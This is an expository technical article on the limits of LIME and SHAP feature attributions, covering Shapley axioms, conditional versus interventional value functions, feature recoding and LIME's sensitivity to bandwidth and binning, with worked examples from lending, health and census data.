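# The limits of LIME and SHAP: approximation error, local validity and graph-structured data

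## What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each assigns every input feature (an applicant's income, a word in an email, a patch of an image) a number for its contribution to the prediction. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, appeared in 2016. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, followed a year later and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) calls the Shapley value the de facto standard for explanation in machine learning, and the paper that introduced SHAP had over 29,000 citations by October 2025. Researchers still disagree about how much people can learn about a model from these numbers.

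Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trained a model on data from the lending company Lending Club to predict from five features whether a borrower would default. For one high-income borrower, the model predicted a default risk of 0.28, twice the average of 0.14. A lender accepting the best 15% of applications would have rejected this borrower. The borrower will want to know why the application scored so badly, but the model is a large collection of decision trees, and a person cannot read the reason from it.

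A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. A *feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature one number. For this borrower, Merrick and Taly obtained 0.10 for the number of recently opened accounts, 0.03 for the address, and 0.00 (to two decimals) for credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income. A positive number means the feature raised the predicted risk.

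These numbers form a *local explanation*, which describes one prediction, while a *global explanation* describes the model over all its inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that the two can differ. For example, the address might make almost no difference to most applications but change the decision on this one.

### LIME, step by step

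LIME fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that approximates the complex one, to the complex model's outputs near the input being explained. This can work because a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to a straight line around any one point.

The procedure first simplifies the input into a list of ones and zeros, each standing for something a person can recognise. For text, a one means that a word is present. For an image, a one means that a patch of similar neighbouring pixels keeps its colours, and a zero means that the patch turns grey. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the version for tables, which a lender would use. It divides the range of each feature into bins, by default four with equal shares of the training data. It then records only whether a value falls into the same bin as the borrower's, so the borrower's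 own record is a row of five ones.

Next LIME generates variations of the borrower's record. For each feature, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. An invented applicant who shares only the borrower's bins for income and credit score is coded as two ones and three zeros. LIME runs the full invented record through the model and stores the predicted risk. After a few thousand rounds, it has a table of simplified applicants with the model's output for each.

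It then weights the rows by distance and fits a linear model to them. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation of an input $x$ is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z$ an invented input, $z'$ its row of ones and zeros, and $D$ a measure of distance. The *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from $x$. The weight is 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and 0.02 at $2\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features at a $K$ small enough for a reader to take in. Their program chooses the $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those features by weighted least squares.

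The coefficients of the fitted surrogate are the explanation. If the coefficient for recently opened accounts were 0.08, being in the borrower's bin for that feature rather than another would add 0.08 to the surrogate's predicted risk. The procedure uses only the model's predictions, not its internals, so the running time is roughly the number of samples times the time for one prediction. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

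In one of the original LIME examples, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers, which its accuracy did not reveal.

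Ribeiro and colleagues want such an explanation to be *faithful*, meaning that it describes what the model does. They ask for this only near the explained input, and they suggest measuring how faithful the explanation is on the sampled points and showing the result to the user alongside the coefficients.

### The Shapley value

Unlike LIME, SHAP comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to assess what a player can expect from a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Any group of players can cooperate, each group earns some amount, and the problem is how to divide what all the players earn together.

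For a prediction, the players are the features. A *coalition* is a subset $S$ of the features that the calculation treats as present. A *value function* $v$ is the rule that gives the model's output $v(S)$ when only that coalition is present. Most models cannot run with half their inputs missing, so the rule has to fill the gap somehow, and there are several ways of doing it. The *marginal contribution* of feature $i$ to coalition $S$ is the change when $i$ joins, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. It usually depends on who is already there. The *Shapley value* deals with this by averaging over all orders in which the features can join. With $d$ features, numbered as the set $N$,

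$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $d!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Two features are few enough to work through by hand. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a small model of disease risk whose inputs are fever and cough. It outputs 90 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common. The patient in question has both. Let $v(S)$ be the average output over patients who share the symptoms in $S$ with this one:

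| Symptoms treated as present | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 25 |
| cough | 50 |
| fever | 45 |
| both | 90 |

If cough is added first, it raises the output by 25, and fever then raises it by 40. If fever is added first, it raises the output by 20, and cough then raises it by 45. Averaging over the two orders gives (25 + 45)/2 = 35 for cough and (40 + 20)/2 = 30 for fever. These sum to 65, the difference between this patient's output of 90 and the average output of 25.

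Shapley values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. This property is called *completeness*, or efficiency in game theory. The loan scores of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.03 add up to 0.27, which is 0.01 short of that difference because of rounding.

Other rules also divide the whole amount. What singles out Shapley's is a set of further conditions, or axioms, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) state as follows in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*:

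- **Symmetry.** Two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same score.
- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

Shapley proved that only one rule meets these three axioms together with completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the argument, and the fever and cough game illustrates it. Once the starting value of 25 is subtracted, the rest splits into simple games, each of which adds a fixed amount only when every member of a particular group is present. Cough alone adds 25, fever alone adds 20, and having both adds a further 20. In each simple game, the dummy axiom assigns zero to features outside the group, and symmetry and completeness together require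 an equal split among its members. By additivity, the scores add up to 25 + 10 = 35 for cough and 20 + 10 = 30 for fever. Any value function can be split this way, so the axioms determine every score once someone has chosen the value function.

### From the Shapley value to SHAP

This rule had been applied to single predictions before 2017. Sarpong and Commey trace the idea to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who divided the difference between a prediction and the expected output among the features and estimated the shares by sampling. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued that a whole family of explanation methods should use the Shapley value, and they introduced a new way to compute it.

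The family consists of methods whose explanation has the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods fit this form, linear LIME among them. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties. *Local accuracy* is completeness under another name. *Missingness* gives no credit to a feature that the explained input lacks. *Consistency* concerns a change of model: if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its score must not fall. The disease model illustrates this. Take away the 10 points for cough alone, so that the output is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and each symptom scores 30. Put an extra 10 points back for every patient with a cough, and cough rises to 35 while fever stays at 30.

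According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties for a given value function. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives the full proof and shows that the theorem needs symmetry as a fourth condition. Lundberg and Lee had thought that consistency implied symmetry, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample.

Their new way of computing the scores, KernelSHAP, turns the average over orders into a regression much like LIME's. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write it as the problem of choosing $\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d$ to minimise

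$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

under two constraints: $\beta_0$ must equal the value of the empty coalition, and all the coefficients together must add up to the value of the full one. With exactly these weights the solution $\beta_i$ is the Shapley value $\phi_i$. Game theorists had the result already; Fumagalli and colleagues credit it to a paper by Abraham Charnes and others from 1988.

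This holds in the disease model. With two features, the two single-symptom coalitions have equal weights. Fitting these two coalitions alone would give 25 for cough and 20 for fever, but the values must sum to 65. Least squares splits the missing 20 evenly, which gives 35 and 30 again.

LIME and KernelSHAP thus differ mainly in how they weight the rows of the regression. LIME's weights fall with distance from the explained input, at a rate the user sets. KernelSHAP's weights depend only on the size of the coalition and are largest when nearly all features are absent or nearly all are present. For the five features of the loan model, a coalition of one or four features has weight 1/5, and a coalition of two or three has weight 1/15. Coalitions of one and four have equal weight because both show a single feature's effect with little else varying.

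An exact solution needs the value of all $2^d$ coalitions. The loan model has 32, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion, so in practice KernelSHAP solves the regression on a sample of coalitions. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, avoids sampling for models built from decision trees by tracking what share of all coalitions would reach each leaf of a tree. Its running time grows with the square of the trees' depth instead of doubling with every added feature. A model of 1,000 trees over 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

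### Target, estimate and inference

A reader can doubt "recently opened accounts: 0.10" in three ways, and evidence that settles one doubt may be irrelevant to the others. Merrick and Taly divide explanation similarly, into formulating a question, approximating the answer and explaining the result.

The *target* is the exact quantity that a method is meant to compute. For SHAP it is the Shapley value under a particular value function. For LIME it is the coefficients the regression would reach with unlimited samples, given the bins, the bandwidth and the limit on features. Whether the target is the right one depends on what the person wanted to know. Merrick and Taly's scores compare the borrower with all applicants. When they compared the same borrower with accepted applicants only, the scores for income and credit score each rose from 0.00 to 0.02, and the score for the debt ratio rose from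 0.00 to 0.03. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly, and they differ because they measure the borrower against different people.

The *estimate* is the number that the program prints, and *estimation error* is the gap between it and the target. More samples shrink this gap, and statistical methods can bound it. The 95% confidence intervals for the loan scores extended at most 0.0007 either side of the estimate, so estimation error is not a serious concern there.

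An *inference* is what somebody concludes from the number. The borrower might conclude that the recent accounts raised this prediction relative to the average applicant, which nearly restates the definition. They might also conclude that opening fewer accounts would have secured the loan, that the model relies on recent accounts for everyone, or that opening accounts makes people default. These last three are further claims about the model or the world. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) make the same distinction between the mathematical form of an explanation and its interpretation, and compare explanations with p-values. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often read it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is wrong even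 when the p-value is calculated correctly.

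## What it means to leave a feature out

To compute $v(S)$ for the loan model, someone must choose what replaces the absent features. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. It helps define the quantity being estimated, so drawing more samples cannot correct a bad choice.

The simplest way to leave a feature out is to replace its value with the one in a fixed *baseline* record. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows how arbitrary this can be, using a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender scores 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1 and makes the same prediction for him. Most methods therefore average over many replacement values, and they differ in where those values come from.

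The *conditional value function* averages over the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. The *interventional value function* averages over background data without regard to the present ones. Write $x_S$ for the explained input's values on $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent features, which vary at random. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

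To estimate the interventional version, a program keeps the borrower's values for the features in $S$, copies the rest from some other applicant, runs the model, and averages over many such applicants. For the conditional version it may copy only from applicants who match the borrower on $S$. (Some papers call the conditional version "observational" and the interventional version "marginal".)

The two versions agree when the features are independent, as fever and cough were in the disease model. Suppose instead that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. Four in five coughing patients also have a fever, so the conditional value of the coalition that contains only cough is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. Half of all patients have a fever, so its interventional value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50. For a patient with both symptoms, the conditional scores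 are 27.5 for cough and 25.5 for fever, and the interventional scores are 29 and 24. Both pairs add up to 53, the prediction minus the average, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

### Which version the software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, KernelSHAP, the best-known SHAP algorithm, assumes that the features are independent, which lets it use the interventional formula instead.

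The 2018 form of TreeSHAP handles absent features differently. Where a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. This approximates the conditional version, but *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) reports that it can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent. A later form of TreeSHAP uses background data and the interventional formula. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) is built for conditional values.

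| Algorithm | Value function in the definition | Value function it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | conditional | interventional |
| TreeSHAP, following training counts | conditional | conditional, roughly |
| TreeSHAP with background data | interventional | interventional |
| shapr | conditional | conditional |

According to the current SHAP documentation, the package computes interventional scores for tree models by default if the user supplies a background data set, and otherwise uses the training counts. Two analysts can therefore run the same function on the same prediction and get scores that measure different things, only because one of them supplied background data. Methods vary even more across the field. Of the 24 algorithms that Chen, Covert and colleagues compare, nine target the conditional version, eight the interventional version and five a single baseline, while two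 come from game theory and involve no model.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. A small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows the problem they see with the conditional version. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5.

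Learning that $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$, so the conditional value of the second feature alone is 1. It contributes 0.5 when added first and nothing when added second, so its score is the average, 0.25. The first feature also gets 0.25. Under the interventional version, fixing $x_2$ does not change how $x_1$ varies, so the first feature scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.

The second feature's nonzero score does not violate the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to the game's value. In the conditional game, the second feature does add something, even though the model's code never uses it. The Shapley axioms hold for whatever value function is chosen, so they don't guarantee that an input absent from the code will score zero.

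The same thing happens in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet when they included it among the features to explain, it received credit in the conditional scores and the other features received less.

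Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A lender might drop ethnicity from a model but keep postcode, which predicts ethnicity. A conditional score for ethnicity would reflect that dependence, and Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers want this. Merrick and Taly, by contrast, regard credit for an unused input as a paradox. Chen, Janizek and colleagues think conditional scores can be useful for detecting bias, but add that analysing correlations can also find such proxies.

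The conditional version also needs a model of the data. Nearly every one of the $2^d$ coalitions needs its own conditional distribution, and estimating these distributions from matching records soon fails. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Few other people in a data set, if any, will have exactly that height, so the average may include only the person being explained.

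### Inputs that cannot occur

The interventional version avoids these problems by mixing values from different people, but some of the mixtures are impossible. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which the marital status "never married" can be combined with the family role "husband". Both values are common, but no record contains the pair. A record with both would be an *off-distribution input*, meaning that it is unlike the data the model was trained on.

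Kumar and colleagues give a case where such inputs are unavoidable. A model has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that vary around zero, and a third, engineered feature, $X_3=X_1X_2$. To compute $v(\{1,2\})$ for the input (1, 2, 2), the program holds the first two features at 1 and 2 and draws the third from the background data, which might give −0.5. It then queries the model at (1, 2, −0.5), even though $X_3$ must be 2 when $X_1$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 2. Six of the eight coalitions almost always produce a record that breaks this rule, and only the empty and full coalitions never do.

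This matters because training did not constrain the model's output at such points. For example, suppose one model returns $X_3$ and another multiplies $X_1$ by $X_2$. They give the same prediction for every record that can exist. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, the scores for (1, 2, 2) are as follows.

| Model and value function | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns $X_3$, interventional | 0 | 0 | 2 |
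| Multiplies $X_1$ by $X_2$, interventional | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either model, conditional | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

A defender of the interventional version can accept this result, since the two programs do read different columns. This defense is weaker for a random forest or a neural network, because the scores may also reflect how the model extrapolates to records that nobody will ever submit. A dishonest provider can also exploit off-distribution queries to distort explanations.

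### When one feature copies another

Both versions have to deal with duplicated information, and Kumar and colleagues work out what this does to the conditional scores. Take features A, B and C, where C is an exact copy of B. Some invented values, measured from the average prediction, make the effect visible:

- A alone is worth 6.
- B alone, C alone, and B with C are each worth 8, because the copy adds no information.
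- A with B, with C, or with both is worth 12.

A adds 6 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and 4 otherwise. Its score is 6/3 + 2 × 4/3 = 4.67. B adds something only when it comes before C. It adds 8 when it comes first, which also happens in a third of the orders, and 6 in the order A, B, C, which is one of the six. Its score is 8/3 + 6/6 = 3.67. C gets the same score as B, so A appears to be the most important feature.

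If we remove C from the list and feed B's value into both slots of the model, no prediction changes for any record that can occur. But with only two orders left, A scores (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and B scores (8 + 6)/2 = 7, so B now ranks above A. B's new score also differs from the sum of B's and C's scores in the longer list, which is about 7.33.

Kumar and colleagues imagine that B is a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly. Two fairness audits of the same function would then give different numbers, depending only on whether the auditor listed C as a feature.

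Treating B and C as a single player gives 5 and 7 again, which works for exact copies. When features overlap only partly, such as income and credit limit, someone has to decide which ones to group, and the scores will depend on that decision. The interventional version is better in one respect, because a feature the model does not use scores zero and adding it does not change the other scores. But the scores then depend on whether the trained model uses B, C or a mixture, and retraining can change that.

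### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is the right answer to the dilemma. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income and credit limit affect each other in ways that may be unknown, but the program's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can set any one of them without changing the rest. Averaging over the other inputs, without conditioning, gives exactly the effect of such a change. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was already the correct quantity, and attempts to bring KernelSHAP closer to the conditional definition make it worse.

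Chen, Janizek and colleagues answer Kumar's group differently. They argue that each version is right for some purpose, and that the user should decide whether the scores ought to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They offer one experiment to support each choice.

For the experiment on fidelity to the model, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default, on data from Lending Club. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each type of score, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and tracked the predicted risk. It fell much faster under the interventional ranking than under the other one. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test measures the same quantity that the interventional score computes. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, that score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$,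 which is exactly the drop in log odds from setting feature $i$ to its average.

To test explanations meant to describe the data rather than the model, researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, chosen at random. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread credit back over the group, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional scores. This result carries more weight because the true genes were chosen independently of both scoring methods. However, interventional scores did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took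 six hours.

The results of the other experiments in this dispute also depend on what counts as the correct answer. Janzing and colleagues tested both versions on linear models, taking $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ as correct, and found larger errors for the conditional version. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional Shapley value as correct. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, they found that every conditional estimator they tried was more accurate than the original KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Both results are sound measurements of distance from a chosen target, but they cannot establish which target to choose.

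Cickovic and Serafino reported a larger test of the independence assumption in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. In one version the features were independent, and in the other they had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They fitted four kinds of model, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by the true weights. Over 500 runs, the agreement was close to perfect for independent features. For correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

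Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation can obscure the real drivers of a model's behaviour. However, they compare the scores with the weights that generated the data, and a fitted model may depend on the features differently. If a random forest gets part of its accuracy from a correlated proxy, a SHAP score that reflects this describes the forest correctly but counts as an error in their test. Their post is good evidence against reading an attribution as a list of what drives the outcome in the world, but much weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the model. Comparing the scores with the linear regression's fitted coefficients would help to show whether they misdescribe the model or only differ from the weights that generated the data.

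The interventional version is better suited to a borrower who wants to know what the lender's program did with the application, although it also reflects how the program behaves on applicants who could not exist. The conditional version is better for finding out what information a prediction draws on, including information that reaches it through proxies.

### What the repairs cost

The conditional version requires estimating the conditional distributions. Aas and colleagues keep KernelSHAP's regression and replace only the step that assumes independence. One of their methods treats the features as jointly normal, which gives the conditional distributions a simple formula. Another keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal formula only for the dependence between features. A third weights the training records by how closely they match the explained input on the present features.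 This works well for coalitions of up to about three features but gets worse beyond that, so they switch to a normal approximation for larger coalitions.

More flexible approaches train a second model to generate the missing features, or to predict the first model's output from any subset of the features. The explanation of one opaque model then depends on the quality of another. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider these approaches more promising but warn that all such estimates will generally be biased. The bias is also hard to measure, because the true conditional distributions are unknown outside simulations.

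Frye and colleagues propose another repair, the *asymmetric Shapley value*, which drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If B causes C in the duplicate example, three orders remain: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. Weighted equally, they give 4.67 to A, 7.33 to B and 0 to C, so the copy loses its credit and B ranks first, as it did when C was not on the feature list. Kumar and colleagues expect the scores of A and B to be entirely unaffected by C under this scheme, but that holds only if the weights keep A equally likely to come before and after B.

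Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric Shapley values to a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features, which included marital status, education and occupation. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts much of what comes later in the order. An analyst could also put effects before causes, which shifts credit towards immediate causes. The credit each feature receives therefore depends heavily on the chosen order, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

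*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes the value function. The new function is meant to capture a feature's total effect on the prediction, including effects that pass through other features. Consider the model that returns $x_1$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the world, setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal 1, and the two features score 0.25 each. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ does not change the prediction, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. The data are identical in both cases, so the analyst must know the causal direction from another source. The shapr package offers both methods, and for causal values it requires the user to specify a partial causal ordering and which groups of features share hidden causes. According to Chen, Covert and colleagues, the causal graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

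### Recoding a feature

Even after someone has chosen a value function, the scores depend on what counts as a feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied this with US census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a tree-based model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with an absolute score of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 equal-width intervals and replaced the exact age with the median age of its interval. With the same model and explainer, the score fell to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth.

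Some of that drop may come from the model's response to the slightly different age in the recoded record. But rounding an age is routine, and few analysts would think to mention it alongside an explanation.

In separate experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model after each recoding. When they grouped age into five or ten intervals, its rank moved by as many as 20 places for some people. They also merged the race categories, for example into Asian and everyone else, and the average score for race fell in every version they tried. These results are weaker evidence against SHAP, because a model given only an age band cannot use the exact age, and a lower score may correctly describe the retrained model.

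Categorical features raise a further problem because programs often split one into several columns. A record might have one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", and an explanation can then credit a low cancer risk both to the 1 in one column and to the 0 in the other. If the explainer treats the columns as separate players, the interventional version will also query the model about people who are both smokers and non-smokers, or neither. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' scores for the original feature. As with B and C, this total may differ from the score the feature would receive as a single player.

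## How well LIME's linear model fits

LIME recodes features by sorting their values into bins, then fits a linear model to a function that is usually not linear. The linear model may therefore fit that function badly. LIME also draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input give different coefficients. Adding samples reduces this variation but not the misfit, so the coefficients can be stable even when the linear model fits badly.

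### A slope that depends on the bandwidth

Suppose a model has one input and returns $f(x)=x-x^3$, and we want to explain its output at $x=0$. The slope there is 1, but beyond about 0.58 in either direction the output falls as $x$ rises. Spread the samples evenly over a wide range, leave out the binning, and give each sample LIME's weight $\exp(-x^2/\sigma^2)$. With unlimited samples, the weighted points act like a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2/2$, and the fitted line has slope

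$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=1-\tfrac{3}{2}\sigma^2.$$

The table also gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the line accounts for.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Fitted slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | −5.00 | 0.51 |

All of these slopes are calculated correctly. The slope of −0.5 is the best linear summary of a region where the output rises in the middle and falls on both sides. But anyone who reads it as the effect of a small increase in $x$ gets the direction wrong. Checking the fit helps only if the user tries enough bandwidths. For example, someone who compared only 1 and 2 would prefer 2, which gives a slope further from the true one.

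A narrow bandwidth wastes most samples by giving them almost no weight. If 1,000 samples lie evenly between −10 and 10, only about 20 fall within 0.2 of zero, and at $\sigma=0.1$ the rest have weights below 0.02. A user can draw more samples when there is one feature, but with 20 features almost no sample will be close to the point being explained on all of them.

### What binning does to a linear model

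Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the coefficients LIME returns when the model being explained is itself linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature, so a feature the model does not use gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and can be zero or negative, even though a linear surrogate could in principle copy the model exactly.

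One test used a model with ten inputs that returns $10x_1-10x_2$. The two features matter equally, yet LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. Reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the second coefficient vanish, but not the first.

The reason is that the surrogate never receives the feature's value, only whether that value falls into the same bin as the explained input's. If the model's true coefficient for feature $j$ is $\lambda_j$, LIME's is

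$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\,(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}}),$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of the feature over samples inside the bin, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the average over samples outside it. If the two averages happen to be equal, the coefficient is zero however large $\lambda_j$ is.

That experiment weighted samples by their ordinary distance from the input, which is not what LIME's software does. The software counts how many bins a sample misses. In a follow-up on the default version, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that the bandwidth has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model, but the number of bins does. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an input with the value 1:

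- With four bins, the input falls between 0 and 5. The average inside is 2.5 and the average outside is −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is $3.33\lambda_j$.
- With five bins, the input falls between −2 and 2. Both averages are 0, and so is the coefficient.

When they ran this case with ten features and 5,000 samples, increasing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten coefficients to nearly zero.

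A zero attribution can be reasonable for a middling value, since the interventional Shapley value of a linear model is also zero for a feature at its average. But for the value 1, the Shapley value is $\lambda_j$ regardless of the bins, whereas LIME's attribution jumps between $3.33\lambda_j$ and 0 depending on the choice of bins, which has nothing to do with the model. LIME's attribution also jumps at the edges of bins. With four bins, an input of −1 gets $-3.33\lambda_j$, the opposite sign from an input of 1.

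Two borrowers who fall in the same bin for every feature get the same LIME explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. The surrogate also predicts the same risk for both, so when the model's predictions differ, it fails to match at least one of them. LIME's coefficients therefore lack the completeness property of Shapley values.

### Too wide or too narrow

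For models that are not linear, the bandwidth matters in the default version too. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default for $d$ features as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, so a sample that falls outside the input's bin on $k$ features has weight $\exp(-k/(1.5d))$. For the loan model with five features, an invented applicant who shares none of the borrower's bins still has a weight of 0.51, which makes the fit barely local. With four bins, as the bandwidth grows further, the coefficient approaches 4/3 of the gap between the average output for samples in the borrower's bin and the average output for all samples. It then describes what the feature does across the whole range of the data.

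At the other extreme, when the bandwidth is very narrow, only samples that share all the borrower's bins keep any weight. The surrogate codes each of them as a row of ones, so the features don't vary and every coefficient goes to zero. Between these extremes, a coefficient can change sign as the bandwidth changes. Garreau and von Luxburg found this for one feature of a model they trained on wine data, and they ruled out sampling noise by repeating the run 100 times at each bandwidth. They recommend a wide bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. A wide bandwidth keeps the coefficients from vanishing, but it gives up much of the locality that justified LIME's use of a simple surrogate.

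Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, saw the same problem with the binning switched off. They used LIME at three bandwidths to explain a random forest trained on wine data. LIME ranked the features differently at 0.75, which they give as the default, than at 100, and at 0.1 all the coefficients were zero. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's output at any bandwidth.

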